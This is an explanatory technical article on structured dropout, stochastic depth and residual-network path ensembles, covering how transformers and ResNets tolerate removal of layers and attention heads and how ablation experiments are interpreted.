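# Structured dropout and the robustness of transformers to losing layers and attention heads

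## Layers, attention heads and what it means to remove one

Structured dropout means training a neural network while randomly switching off whole parts of it, such as layers or attention heads. A network trained this way usually keeps working when such parts are later removed permanently. Many networks trained without structured dropout also tolerate losing parts, sometimes a large share of them. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues report in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) that, with a little repair training, they could delete roughly half the layers of the language model Llama-2-70B before its scores on question-answering tests collapsed.

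Engineers care about removing parts of a network because smaller models cost less to run. Removal also matters for interpretability, the field that tries to work out how a trained network produces its outputs, because one of the field's standard methods is to remove a component and see what the network does worse. If nothing gets worse, the component may have been doing nothing useful, or another part of the network may be able to do its work. Telling these two cases apart is the main difficulty in interpreting the experiments, and it requires some knowledge of how a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, works.

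### A running sum

A transformer works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that share one design. The first transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues presented in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), used vectors of 512 numbers and stacks of six layers; GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers. Each layer consists of an attention step followed by a feed-forward step. For the purposes of removal, the important thing is that a layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds to it:

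x(l+1) = x(l) + f(x(l))

Here x(l) is the vector that enters layer l, and f(x(l)) is the combined output of the layer's attention and feed-forward steps. Each layer's f has its own learned weights. The x(l) outside f on the right-hand side is the residual connection, which carries the input forward whatever the layer does. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

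Suppose a network has three layers and its stream is a single number that starts at 10. The first layer adds 20% of whatever it receives, the second 10% and the third 50%, so the stream goes from 10 to 12, then 13.2, then 19.8. If the second layer is deleted, the 12 goes straight to the third layer, which adds 6, and the network outputs 18. The output is different, but the input still reaches it through the other two layers. In a plain chain, where each layer passes on only its own output, silencing the second layer would leave the third with no input.

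The third layer, however, received 12 instead of the usual 13.2. During training, its input had always passed through the second layer. Gromov and colleagues point out that such a mismatch should in general be very damaging. But they suppose that, past a certain depth, each layer changes the stream only slightly. The input to layer l is then close to the input to layer l−1, so the layer after a gap receives something near what it had in training. They also note that the effects of a gap cascade, because every later layer computes from an altered input. Deleting a layer near the start should therefore do more harm than deleting one near the end.

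### Inside a layer

The attention step moves information between positions in the text. It consists of several attention heads working in parallel, eight per layer in the base version of the original transformer. For a given position, a head computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector from each position it can attend to. It turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to average a third set of vectors, the values. A head can thus copy a name from early in a sentence to the position where the model has to predict it.

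Vaswani and colleagues described the output of the attention step as the heads' results joined end to end and multiplied by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to running each head alone, multiplying its result by its own slice of that matrix, and adding the product to the residual stream. So a head, like a layer, supplies one term of a sum, and an experimenter can remove that term without changing the other heads in the same layer.

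Models built for translation, like the original transformer, have an encoder stack that processes the source sentence and a decoder stack that produces the translation. Additional attention heads carry information from the encoder to the decoder. GPT-3 and most language models since have only a decoder.

The feed-forward step processes each position separately. In the original design, it multiplies that position's vector by a matrix that widens it from 512 numbers to 2,048, sets any negative numbers to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix that brings it back to 512. Many papers call this step the MLP, short for multilayer perceptron.

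Layer normalisation keeps the numbers in a steady range. *Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016) takes the mean and standard deviation across all the units of a layer for a single input, then subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. A learned gain then rescales the result, and a learned bias shifts it. The calculation is the same in training and in use.

Where the designers put the normalisation affects how clean a removal is. The original transformer normalises after the addition, LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x)), where a sub-layer is either of the two steps. So does BERT, an influential language model of 2018, as *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) notes, and this matters because the older experiments on removing heads used these two designs. Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, give the form that has since become the default,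 in GPT-3 and LLaMA among others:

x(l+1) = x(l) + F(LN(x(l)))

*KiteNorm* (2026) describes the same shift among large models. In the newer form, nothing interrupts the residual connection, so what it carries is exactly a running sum. In the older form, every step rescales the whole sum, so removing one term also changes the size of everything carried forward. Some rescaling still occurs in the newer models, because they normalise once more just before producing the logits. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that removing a head can shrink the final sum, and that the last normalisation then scales up whatever remains.

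### Dropout, ordinary and structured

Ordinary dropout acts on single units. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues introduced it in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012), omitting each hidden unit with a probability of 0.5 every time they presented a training example. They wanted to break up co-adaptation, in which a unit is useful only alongside several specific others, because it tends to fit the training data and fail on new data. If any of its neighbours may be missing, a unit has to be useful in many different combinations. After training, they used all the units and halved their outgoing weights, since twice as many units were active. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the best published result for a plain network of this type was 160 test errors. Dropout together with a cap on the size of the weights reduced this to about 130.

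Ordinary dropout zeroes scattered units in a layer but practically never removes the whole layer. Vaswani and colleagues applied it to the output of every sub-layer with a drop rate of 0.1, so about nine-tenths of the numbers were kept at each step, and the chance of dropping all 512 at once was negligible. A transformer trained this way is therefore not trained to work without a whole layer.

Structured dropout trains a network with whole groups of its weights randomly removed. In *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout*, Fan, Grave and Joulin (2019) start from DropConnect, a relative of dropout that multiplies every weight in the network by its own random 0 or 1. They require all the weights in a predefined group to share the same value, so if M is the mask and G is a group, M[i] = M[j] for every i and j in G. The group can be an attention head, a feed-forward matrix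 or an entire layer, and each training step either keeps or drops all of it.

If a 12-layer network drops each layer independently with probability 0.2, an average of 2.4 layers are missing at each training step, and all 12 are present in only about 7% of steps. The third layer usually gets its input from the second, but gets it directly from the first when the second is dropped. The network is therefore regularly trained with the mismatch that deleting a layer causes.

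### Removing parts from a trained network

Ablation and pruning both disable a component after training. Ablation is an experiment that replaces the component's output during a run to see what changes, while pruning removes the component permanently to make the model smaller or faster. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) did both in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*. For their ablations, they multiplied each head's output by a switch set to 1 or 0. A 0 hides the head from the rest of the network, but the computer can still spend time calculating it. They made the model faster by cutting heads out.

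Researchers often follow pruning with healing, a short round of further training to repair the damage. Gromov and colleagues used 164 million or 328 million tokens of ordinary web text for this. Because the network can relearn during healing, a test score taken afterwards is weaker evidence of what the missing part did than a score taken straight after the removal.

Ablating a component means replacing its output, and the choice of replacement matters. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, describe the usual options. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a set of inputs. Resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on a different, randomly drawn input. In a network of the newer design, deleting a layer is equivalent to zero-ablating everything the layer adds to the stream.

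*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) objects that zero is an arbitrary value and that there is no reason to treat it as neutral for the model. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) repeats interpretability researcher Neel Nanda's example of a head that adds 100 to the stream on every input. The head passes on no information about the input, but the later layers have learned to work with the extra 100, so setting the head's output to zero may wreck the model's performance. Mean ablation would leave the 100 in place and correctly show that the head is uninformative.

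*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes a head's output as a fixed average plus a deviation that depends on the input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. The paper uses zero ablation rather than mean ablation because it examines what happens when a group of heads is completely off, and because mean ablation often failed to separate one group from another.

Li and Janson divide the damage from an ablation into two parts, deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the current input. Spoofing is the damage done when the replacement value disrupts the later layers, either because it resembles the output for some other input or because it is inconsistent with the rest of the residual stream. To minimize spoofing, they search for the replacement constant that does the least damage, a method they call optimal ablation.

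They tested optimal ablation on GPT-2-small, which had to name the recipient in sentences where, for example, Mary and John go to a store and Mary gives an apple to John. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resample ablation. The best constant reveals no more about the input than a zero does, so the difference must come from spoofing. Most of a typical component's apparent importance on this task was therefore a side effect of the method used to remove it.

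The size of the damage also depends on the measure. Language models are usually measured by perplexity, which is the inverse of the Nth root of the probability that a model gives to a text of N words. A model that gives equal probability to 20 possible words at every step has a perplexity of 20, and lower is better. BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues introduced in *Bleu* (2002), scores a machine translation by the word sequences it shares with professional translations and penalizes translations that are too short. Higher is better, and the original transformer scored 28.4 on English-to-German translation. Many later tests report accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where random guessing among four options scores 25% on average.

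### Direct and total effect

Even with a good replacement value and a suitable measure, an ablation mixes two things together: what the component itself put into the output, and how the rest of the network behaves in its absence. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, borrow a distinction from the theory of causal inference to separate them. Let Z be the component's output, which changes from z to z′, and let Y be the logit of interest. The total effect lets the change run through all the later layers:

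TE = Y(Z = z′) − Y(Z = z)

The direct effect makes the same change but holds every other component, M, at the value m that it had in the intact run:

DE = Y(Z = z′, M = m) − Y(Z = z)

In the three-layer example, the second layer contributed 1.2, so the direct effect of deleting it is −1.2. The final number fell by 1.8 because the third layer, working from a smaller input, also added 0.6 less (6 instead of 6.6). In a real transformer, one can estimate the direct effect of deleting a component without rerunning the model, by converting the component's output into logits. This works because the logits are a sum of contributions, apart from the scaling in the last normalisation.

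The total effect is the larger of the two here, as one would expect, because removing a component takes away its contribution and may also disrupt later layers. But the total effect can also be smaller. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a head that adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token. Ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2 because something later in the model makes up the other 0.3, an effect researchers call self-repair. If it had made up the full 0.5, the total effect would have been zero, the same as for a head that never contributed anything. Rushing and Nanda ask whether such a head is irrelevant, or important but compensated for. The ablation score alone doesn't distinguish these cases.

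## Stochastic depth, or training an image network with layers missing

Dropout of whole layers began in image recognition, as a way to train very deep networks. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues introduced the residual network, or ResNet, a convolutional network (one that slides small learned filters across an image) with a residual connection around every block. These connections made it possible to train 152 layers, but training still took weeks. In very deep networks, gradients, the signals by which training adjusts each weight, also tend to shrink on the way back from the output to the early layers, and the features that early layers compute tend to fade on the way forward. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth*, proposed leaving out some layers during training and using all of them afterward.

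### A gate on every block

In most of their ResNets, each block contains two convolutional layers, so a 110-layer network has 54 blocks plus an input and an output layer. To each block they added a gate, b(l), which is either 1 or 0:

x(l+1) = ReLU(x(l) + b(l) · f(x(l)))

This is the same sum as in a transformer layer, with the gate and a ReLU added. The ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. When the gate is 0, only x(l) remains inside the ReLU, and it passes through unchanged because it came out of an earlier ReLU and so contains no negative numbers. Training draws new gates for every mini-batch, the group of 128 images used for one weight update.

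The probability that a block's gate is 1 is its survival probability, p(l). Huang and colleagues reasoned that later blocks build on the simple features that early blocks extract, so the early ones should be present more reliably. They lowered the survival probability in a straight line, from 1 at the input to p(L) at the last of the L blocks:

p(l) = 1 − (l/L)(1 − p(L))

"Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth" sets p(L), the last block's survival probability, to 0.5. In the 54-block network, the first block then survives 99% of the time and block 27 survives 75% of the time. The survival probabilities add up to 40.25, so training uses about 40 blocks on average, and the number rarely falls below 34 or rises above 46. Skipping the computation for dropped blocks cut training time by about a quarter, in one case from 20 hours 42 minutes to 15 hours 7 minutes.

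After training, every block stays on. But the last block contributed to only half of the updates, and the weights after it have adapted to that. Huang and colleagues therefore multiply each block's output by its survival probability:

x(l+1) = ReLU(x(l) + p(l) · f(x(l)))

Halving the weights after ordinary dropout serves the same purpose. Later versions often rescale during training instead. In *Intermediate Loss Regularization for CTC-based Speech Recognition*, Lee and Watanabe (2021) used the same survival rule in transformers that transcribe speech, and divided the output of each surviving layer by p(l). A layer with a survival probability of 0.5 then adds double its output half the time, which averages to its normal output, so the finished network needs no correction.

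### Test errors

Huang and colleagues compared each network with an identical one they trained at full depth throughout. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain tiny pictures in 10 and 100 classes, SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and ImageNet contains 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The table gives the percentage of images each network misclassified.

| Images | Layers | Full depth throughout | Stochastic depth |
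|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 110 | 6.41% | 5.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,202 | 6.67% | 4.91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 110 | 27.76% | 24.98% |
| SVHN | 152 | 1.80% | 1.75% |
| ImageNet | 152 | 21.78% | 21.98% |

Huang and colleagues give the CIFAR-100 baseline as 27.76% in their results table and 27.22% in their text. The figure above comes from the table. Using the one from the text would make the improvement 2.2 percentage points instead of 2.8.

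With stochastic depth, the 110-layer network made 116 fewer mistakes on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, a gain of 1.16 points. On SVHN the difference was about 13 images in 26,032, too few to mean much. Huang and colleagues report a single figure for each setting, without the spread over repeated runs. Hayou and Ayed (2021), in *Regularization in ResNet with Stochastic Depth*, trained similar networks on CIFAR-10 four times each and found standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.2 points at moderate drop rates, so chance is unlikely to explain the CIFAR-10 gain.

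The 1,202-layer network did worse than the 110-layer one when both were trained at full depth, and better when both were trained with stochastic depth. On ImageNet, stochastic depth did not lower the error of the 152-layer network. After 90 passes through the training images, the error was 23.38% with stochastic depth and 23.06% without it, and the gap was similar after 30 more passes. Huang and colleagues suggest that the network may be too small for ImageNet, leaving little excess capacity for the method to restrain.

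They also found that a network must be deep enough to benefit much from stochastic depth. Lee and Watanabe found the same in speech recognition. On recordings of people reading from the Wall Street Journal, stochastic depth lowered the word error rate from 13.9% to 12.7% with 24 layers and from 13.8% to 12.9% with 48, but only from 16.5% to 16.2% with 12.

### Why the error falls

Huang and colleagues offer two explanations, stronger gradients and an implicit ensemble. Dropping blocks gives gradients a shorter path from the output back to the early layers. They recorded the average size of the gradient at the first convolutional layer of the first block, and it was larger with stochastic depth throughout training, especially after the scheduled cuts in the learning rate. This does not establish whether stronger gradients lowered the test error, because they did not change the gradients without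 also dropping blocks. The full-depth networks may have had smaller gradients because they had nearly memorised their training images and had few errors left to correct.

Hayou and Ayed analysed the gradients mathematically in an idealised ResNet with very wide layers and random starting weights. There the gradients explode instead of vanishing, and their squared size doubles with every block they pass through backwards. With stochastic depth it grows by a factor of 1 + p(l) per block, so for 50 blocks that each survive half the time, the growth is about a million times smaller. Dividing every block's output by the square root of the number of blocks also prevents the explosion. Hayou and Ayed did this in a 110-layer ResNet, and stochastic depth still reduced the CIFAR-10 error from 6.37% to 5.7%. Better gradients are therefore very unlikely to be the whole explanation, but they could still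 play some part later in training, because the division guarantees well-behaved gradients only at the start.

In the ensemble explanation, the gates produce many networks that share one set of weights. With 54 blocks there are 2^54 possible networks, about 18 quadrillion, and each mini-batch trains one of them. Huang and colleagues interpret the rescaled network at test time as a combination of them all, and averaging the predictions of many different networks usually reduces errors.

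However, training on CIFAR-10 involved only about 176,000 updates, so almost none of these networks had an update of their own. The rescaled network also runs only once, with each gate set to a fraction, so it does not average predictions. *Co-training 2^L Submodels for Visual Recognition* (Touvron, Cord and colleagues, 2022) derives the test-time network as an average over the gates and compares it to averaging the weights of several models. In a network with ReLUs, averaging weights can give different results from averaging predictions. Huang and colleagues did not compare their rescaled network with a true average over sampled networks, so calling it an ensemble remains an interpretation.

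Hayou and Ayed propose a third explanation, which bears more directly on removing layers. Using a second-order approximation, they show that training with random gates is roughly equivalent to training the rescaled network on a modified loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce):

loss ≈ loss of the rescaled network + (1/2L) Σ p(l)(1 − p(l)) g(l)

The sum runs over all the blocks. For a squared-error loss, g(l) is, to a first approximation, proportional to the square of the change in the network's output when block l is removed. Training therefore favours weights for which removing any one block changes the output little. The factor p(l)(1 − p(l)) is largest when a block survives half the time, and zero when it always survives.

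If this is right, tolerance to missing blocks is part of how the method lowers the error. Huang and colleagues wanted easier training and lower error, and they measured both with every block in place, so they had no separate use for that tolerance.

### Skipping blocks at run time

Later work on residual networks as ensembles of short paths tested whether stochastic depth makes networks more tolerant of deleted blocks. Korol, Beck and Castrillon (2025), in *Leveraging Stochastic Depth Training for Adaptive Inference*, aimed to use this tolerance to let small devices skip part of a network when requests arrive faster than the device can process them. Across 500 different choices of blocks to skip, a 110-layer ResNet trained with stochastic depth was on average much more accurate than one trained normally.

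The choice of blocks to skip greatly affects accuracy. With 37 of the 54 blocks skipped, the best and worst choices differed by 49.61 percentage points. Trying every combination is impossible, so Korol and colleagues skipped one block at a time, ranked the blocks by the network's accuracy without each one, and then skipped the least important ones together. They always kept the first block of each of the network's three segments.

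On CIFAR-10, skipping 20 blocks this way lowered accuracy by 0.23% without retraining. Skipping 36 lowered it to 81.51%, about ten points below the full network. The decline was steeper on CIFAR-100. Korol and colleagues used the test images both to rank the blocks and to report the results, so these figures are probably slightly too favorable. In a trial on a small single-board computer, adaptive skipping let the device process 1.97 times as many CIFAR-10 images, with a 3.13% loss in accuracy. On CIFAR-100, it processed 1.22 times as many, with a 0.71% loss.

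The range of network depths sampled during training may explain part of this pattern. Under the original settings, training would occasionally produce a network of 34 blocks, which is what remains after skipping 20, but practically never one of 18. Lee and Watanabe similarly point out that because each layer has its own gate, the upper layers are almost never all dropped at once, so the lower layers can keep relying on whichever ones remain.

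*ADMN* (2025) describes a system that faced this limit. It uses a separate vision transformer for each kind of input, such as ordinary images and depth maps, and may need to switch one transformer off completely. The transformers trained with a drop rate of 0.2 under LayerDrop, which *Layer Pruning on Demand with Intermediate CTC* (2021) describes as stochastic depth applied to layer pruning. At that rate, all 12 layers of one transformer would hardly ever be missing together during training, so the result of removing them all would be unpredictable. The system's training therefore included a separate 10% chance of dropping a whole transformer.

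### DropPath in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats them much as a language model treats tokens. Stochastic depth, often called DropPath, is common in training these models. *Domain-Specific Self-Supervised Pre-training for Agricultural Disease Classification* (2026) gives a typical definition, in which the drop rate rises linearly to 0.3 at the last layer, with rescaling during training.

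The gates now usually differ between images in a mini-batch. Touvron and colleagues point out that timm, a widely used software library, computes a layer's output for every image and then replaces the dropped outputs with zeros, so it doesn't save computation as Huang and colleagues had intended. Touvron and colleagues' version runs each layer only on the images for which it isn't dropped. For ViT-H, a large vision transformer with 32 layers, this reduced peak memory from 27.6 to 15.2 gigabytes, but the time per pass through the data fell only from 12 minutes to 11.

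The attention step and the feed-forward step of a layer can each have a gate, so Touvron and colleagues count 2^64 possible networks for ViT-H, which has 32 layers. They train it with a drop rate of 0.6, so both steps of a given layer are missing 36% of the time. The rate for ViT-S, their smallest model, is 0.05.

These rates are the same at every depth. A drop rate that rises linearly from zero could not average 0.6, because the last layers would need rates above 1. Huang and colleagues found that the linear rule did better than a uniform rate, but they compared the two at the same p(L), where the uniform rule drops about twice as many blocks. When Hayou and Ayed kept the average number of blocks equal, the uniform rule did better on CIFAR-10. With 80% of the blocks surviving on average, its error was 5.7%, compared with 6.1% for the linear rule.

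Engineers mostly treat the drop rate as a setting to tune for accuracy. In *Growing to See*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) trained vision transformers with DINOv3, a method that learns from unlabelled images, using a uniform drop rate of 0.3 with one learning-rate schedule and 0.1 with another. *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* (2026) also reports a rate of 0.1 with the DINOv3 code. When Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues raised the rate from 0.1 to 0.3, the accuracy of a simple classifier on the model's features rose by 0.18 points under one schedule and fell by 0.50 to 0.88 points under three others. They also trained models to fill in hidden parts of an image, first without stochastic depth, then with rates of 0.2 or 0.3 while fine-tuning on labelled images.

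Touvron and colleagues found that some of these networks still classified images well with many layers removed. They improved the reduced networks further by running each image through two copies of the network, each with layers removed at random, and training each copy to match both the correct label and the other copy's output. This also raised the accuracy of the complete ViT-H on ImageNet from 84.9% to 85.5%.

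In *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers*, Viespoli and Nanni (2026) removed 20% of the 40 blocks of DINOv2-Giant, a predecessor of the DINOv3 models. Without retraining, the pruned model lost less than 1% of its ImageNet accuracy, in relative terms, and processed images 1.24 times as fast. DINOv2 had the most redundancy of the models they tested. Its drop rate during training may be one reason, but it is also much deeper than the others, which have 12 or 24 blocks, and it was trained on different data.

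## Residual networks as ensembles of short paths

Networks trained at full depth can also work with blocks missing. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted blocks from ordinary ResNets after training and found that removing almost any single block made no noticeable difference. They explained this by describing a residual network as a collection of many paths from input to output, all but one of them shorter than the full network. In their view, these paths behave like an ensemble, so the network can still work when some are removed.

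### Eight paths through three blocks

Take a network of three blocks with input x0 and output x3. Substituting each block's input into the next block gives:

x3 = x2 + f3(x2)

x3 = x1 + f2(x1) + f3(x1 + f2(x1))

x3 = x0 + f1(x0) + f2(x0 + f1(x0)) + f3(x0 + f1(x0) + f2(x0 + f1(x0)))

At each block, data can go through f or take the residual connection around it. Three blocks therefore give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths, and n blocks give 2^n.

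In the earlier three-layer example, the output was 10 × (1 + 0.2) × (1 + 0.1) × (1 + 0.5) = 19.8. Multiplying this out gives one term for each path.

| Blocks on the path | Contribution | After deleting block 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | gone |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.2 | gone |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.5 | gone |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.1 | gone |
| Total | 19.8 | 18 |

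Deleting the second block removes half of the paths but only 9% of the output. A plain chain has only one path to lose.

### Deleting and shuffling blocks

Veit and colleagues ran their main tests on CIFAR-10 with a 110-layer ResNet, which has 54 blocks. For comparison, they trained a 15-layer VGG, a convolutional network without residual connections, and gave all its layers the same width so that they could remove any one of them. Removing any one layer left the VGG no better than random guessing, which is wrong 90% of the time with ten classes. The ResNet's error barely changed when they removed a single block, though it rose modestly if the block was one of the few that reduce the image's resolution. A 200-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet behaved similarly, but its resolution-reducing blocks mattered more.

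They then deleted several blocks at once, chosen at random, and the error rose smoothly with the number missing. With ten blocks gone it was around 20%, compared with about 6% for a complete network. Veit and colleagues call this a slight drop in performance, although the error had roughly tripled. With 20 blocks gone, the drop was severe. Ten deletions leave 2^44 of the original 2^54 paths, about a thousandth. (The paper prints a factor of 10^-6, which is a slip.)

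In another test they swapped random pairs of blocks that had matching dimensions. The swaps created paths that never existed during training, in which later blocks ran before earlier ones. The error again rose smoothly with the amount of shuffling.

Veit and colleagues took the smooth curves as evidence that the paths form something like an ensemble, which also gets worse gradually as it loses members. The curves fit other explanations too. For example, if each block made a small correction to a shared result, removing more blocks would also make the result gradually worse.

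### Which paths carry the gradient

The number of paths through exactly k of the 54 blocks is C(54, k), the number of ways to choose k items from 54. These counts follow a binomial distribution centred on 27, and more than 95% of the paths go through between 19 and 35 blocks.

To find out which path lengths matter in training, Veit and colleagues measured gradients in a trained network. They ran a batch of images forward through all the blocks. In the backward pass, they picked k blocks at random, sent the gradient through those, and sent it along the residual connections around the remaining blocks. They took 1,000 measurements for each length k. The gradient that reached the input shrank roughly exponentially as k grew. They estimated each length's total contribution by multiplying the average size of this gradient by the number of paths of that length. Almost all of the gradient came from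 paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up only 0.45% of all paths.

A simple calculation reproduces this pattern. Suppose every block on a path shrinks the gradient to a quarter of its size. Paths of length k then together contribute C(54, k) × 0.25^k. This contribution is largest for paths of 10 and 11 blocks, and paths of 5 to 17 blocks account for about 97% of the total. There are too few shorter paths to add much, and the gradient through longer paths is too small.

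The multiplication assumes that gradients from different paths point in the same direction and add up. If their directions were random, the total from N paths would grow with the square root of N instead of N. Short paths would then make up an even larger share of the total, because the longer paths' share comes from how many of them there are. The estimate is therefore rough, but this error would not change its conclusion.

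Veit and colleagues checked the result by training a new network that never used long paths. For each batch they kept 23 of the 54 blocks, chosen at random, so the path lengths centred on 11.5. This network had an error of 5.96%, against 6.10% for one trained at full depth, but the difference was not statistically significant. They concluded that training does not need the long paths. However, dropping blocks at random is a form of stochastic depth, which Huang and colleagues found lowered the error on CIFAR-10. A benefit from the random dropping could therefore have offset harm from losing the long paths.

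### How deletion changes the mix of paths

A path of length x survives the deletion of d blocks only if all its blocks are among the n − d that remain. The fraction of such paths left is:

C(n − d, x) / C(n, x)

Deleting blocks removes a far larger share of long paths than of short ones. With 10 of 54 blocks deleted, 34% of the paths of length 5 remain, 10% of those of length 10, and 0.008% of those of length 30. Deleting one block halves the total number of paths but removes only about a fifth of those of length 11.

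Veit and colleagues use this to explain why the network stayed accurate until about ten deletions. The explanation works only if the surviving paths are highly redundant, because ten deletions leave just 8% of the paths of length 11, where the gradient is near its peak. Twenty deletions leave 9% of the paths of length 5 and 0.5% of those of length 10, which fits the severe drop in accuracy.

When Veit and colleagues repeated the single-block deletions on a network trained with stochastic depth, they found it only slightly more resilient than the ordinary network, and the improvement was apparently confined to the blocks that reduce resolution. A large improvement was hardly possible, because losing a single block barely hurt the ordinary network. The benefit was much larger when Korol and colleagues skipped many blocks at once, so stochastic depth seems to help mainly when a large part of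 the network is missing.

### Whether the output is a sum of paths

The table can list eight separate contributions because each layer in that example multiplies its input by a fixed number, but real blocks are nonlinear. Suppose a network's input is 8, its first block adds 4, and its second block adds any amount by which the stream exceeds 10. The stream goes from 8 to 12 and then to 14. If the second block received the 8 and the 4 separately, it would add nothing to either, and the paths would total only 12. It adds the remaining 2 only when it receives their sum.

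*Backpropagation as a Nilpotent Linear System* (2026) proves that the gradient at any layer of a residual network exactly equals a sum over all the paths leading back to it. Each path contributes the product of its blocks' Jacobians, the matrices that describe how a block's output responds to small changes in its input. The Jacobians depend on the activations from the full forward pass, so even these paths are not independent. The decomposition behind the gradient measurements is still sound, but it is only an analogy when applied to the network's output.

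Mathematicians can split the output into path-like terms by approximation. Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, multiply every block's output by a small number λ and expand the result:

output = x + λ Σ F_i(x) + λ² Σ F_j′(x) F_i(x) + …

The second sum covers every pair in which block i comes before block j. Its terms contain the slope of the later block, F_j′, whereas a literal path would feed block i's output into block j. *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (2024) also needs an approximation of this kind, a generalised Taylor series, to divide a network of two nonlinear blocks into four paths. Dherin and Munn regard their expansion as a proof of the ensemble view, but add that the analogy with an ordinary ensemble is inexact because the paths share parameters. Veit and colleagues had also written that residual networks are "not strict ensembles".

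The most direct test is in *Do ResNets Route?* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which ran two standard ResNets trained on ImageNet, one with 8 blocks and one with 16, with every combination of blocks switched off (256 combinations for the smaller network and 65,536 for the larger). If the complete network were an average of these reduced networks, averaging their outputs should give its predictions. The average chose the same class as the complete network for only 0.6% of images with 8 blocks and 2.5% with 16, compared with the 0.1% expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes.

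They then calculated what each set of blocks contributes jointly, beyond the contributions of its smaller subsets. For two blocks, this interaction is:

(output with both) − (output with the first only) − (output with the second only) + (output with neither)

In the example with the threshold at 10, the interaction is 14 − 12 − 8 + 8 = 2, the part that belonged to no single path. In the linear example, the interaction for blocks 1 and 3 is 18 − 12 − 15 + 10 = 1, the same as the path's contribution in the table. Interactions therefore extend the idea of a path's contribution to nonlinear networks, and always add up to the true output.

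The interactions were strongest among sets of 5 blocks in the 8-block ResNet and sets of 10 in the 16-block ResNet. In the smaller network, sets of up to 3 blocks accounted for only about 14% of the total squared interaction size. So these networks do not work as a sum of simple contributions from short paths.

However, both networks are much shallower than the 54-block network, and a random combination leaves out half the blocks on average, a far larger share than the ten deletions that the deeper network partly withstood. Yan and colleagues also show mathematically that interactions among many blocks fade when each block changes the stream only a little. In a very deep network, each change may be small enough for short paths to dominate, though going from 8 blocks to 16 did not move the peak towards proportionally smaller sets. They used networks trained at full depth, so averaging might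 still work better after training with stochastic depth.

### Depth that grows during training

The balance between short and long paths can change as a network learns. Littwin and Wolf (2016), in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, analysed it with spin-glass models, which physicists developed to describe disordered magnets. In their model of a network with p layers, the weight of paths of length r is proportional to:

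C(p − 1, r − 1) β^r

The number β increases with the size of the network's weights. As in the calculation where the gradient shrinks to a quarter, paths of middling length are the most numerous, but each extra step multiplies a path's strength by a constant. In a very deep network, the paths' total strength concentrates in those whose length is around a fraction β/(1 + β) of the full depth, which is a third if β is 0.5 and two-thirds if β is 2.

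With common starting weights, β is below 1, so short paths dominate at first. Littwin and Wolf argue that training then raises β, mainly through batch normalisation, which standardises each feature over the mini-batch and multiplies it by a learned scale. Larger scales give more weight to paths through more blocks. In a 10-layer ResNet they trained on artificial data, the scales grew, and in a network without batch normalisation, the weights grew instead. On this view, training begins with an easy, shallow problem and gradually uses more of the capacity of a deeper network.

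The derivation assumes, among other things, that the network's weights repeat evenly throughout its connections and that its ReLUs activate independently. Littwin and Wolf acknowledge that such assumptions do not hold in real networks, so the predicted depths are not quantitatively reliable. The growth also does not necessarily make the long paths dominant. When Veit and colleagues measured gradients after training, paths of about a fifth of the full depth still contributed most.

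### Building wider instead of deeper

If a residual network's accuracy comes mostly from its short paths, a shallow network with enough of them should match a deep one. Abdi and Nahavandi tested this in *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) by putting several functions side by side in every block and adding their outputs to the residual stream. They trained two such networks on CIFAR-10, each with about 1.7 million parameters, the same as a 110-layer ResNet. A 14-layer network with ten functions per block had an error of 6.42%, close to the 6.37% published for the deep ResNet. An 8-layer network with 23 functions per block did worse, at 7.37%.

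In a second comparison, they trained each network five times. A 30-layer network with four functions per block had a median error of 5.89%, compared with 6.02% for a 110-layer ResNet of the same size. With fewer parameters, an 8-layer network of this type had an error of 9.28%, compared with 7.75% for a 24-layer ResNet. They concluded that width can replace depth once a network is deep enough.

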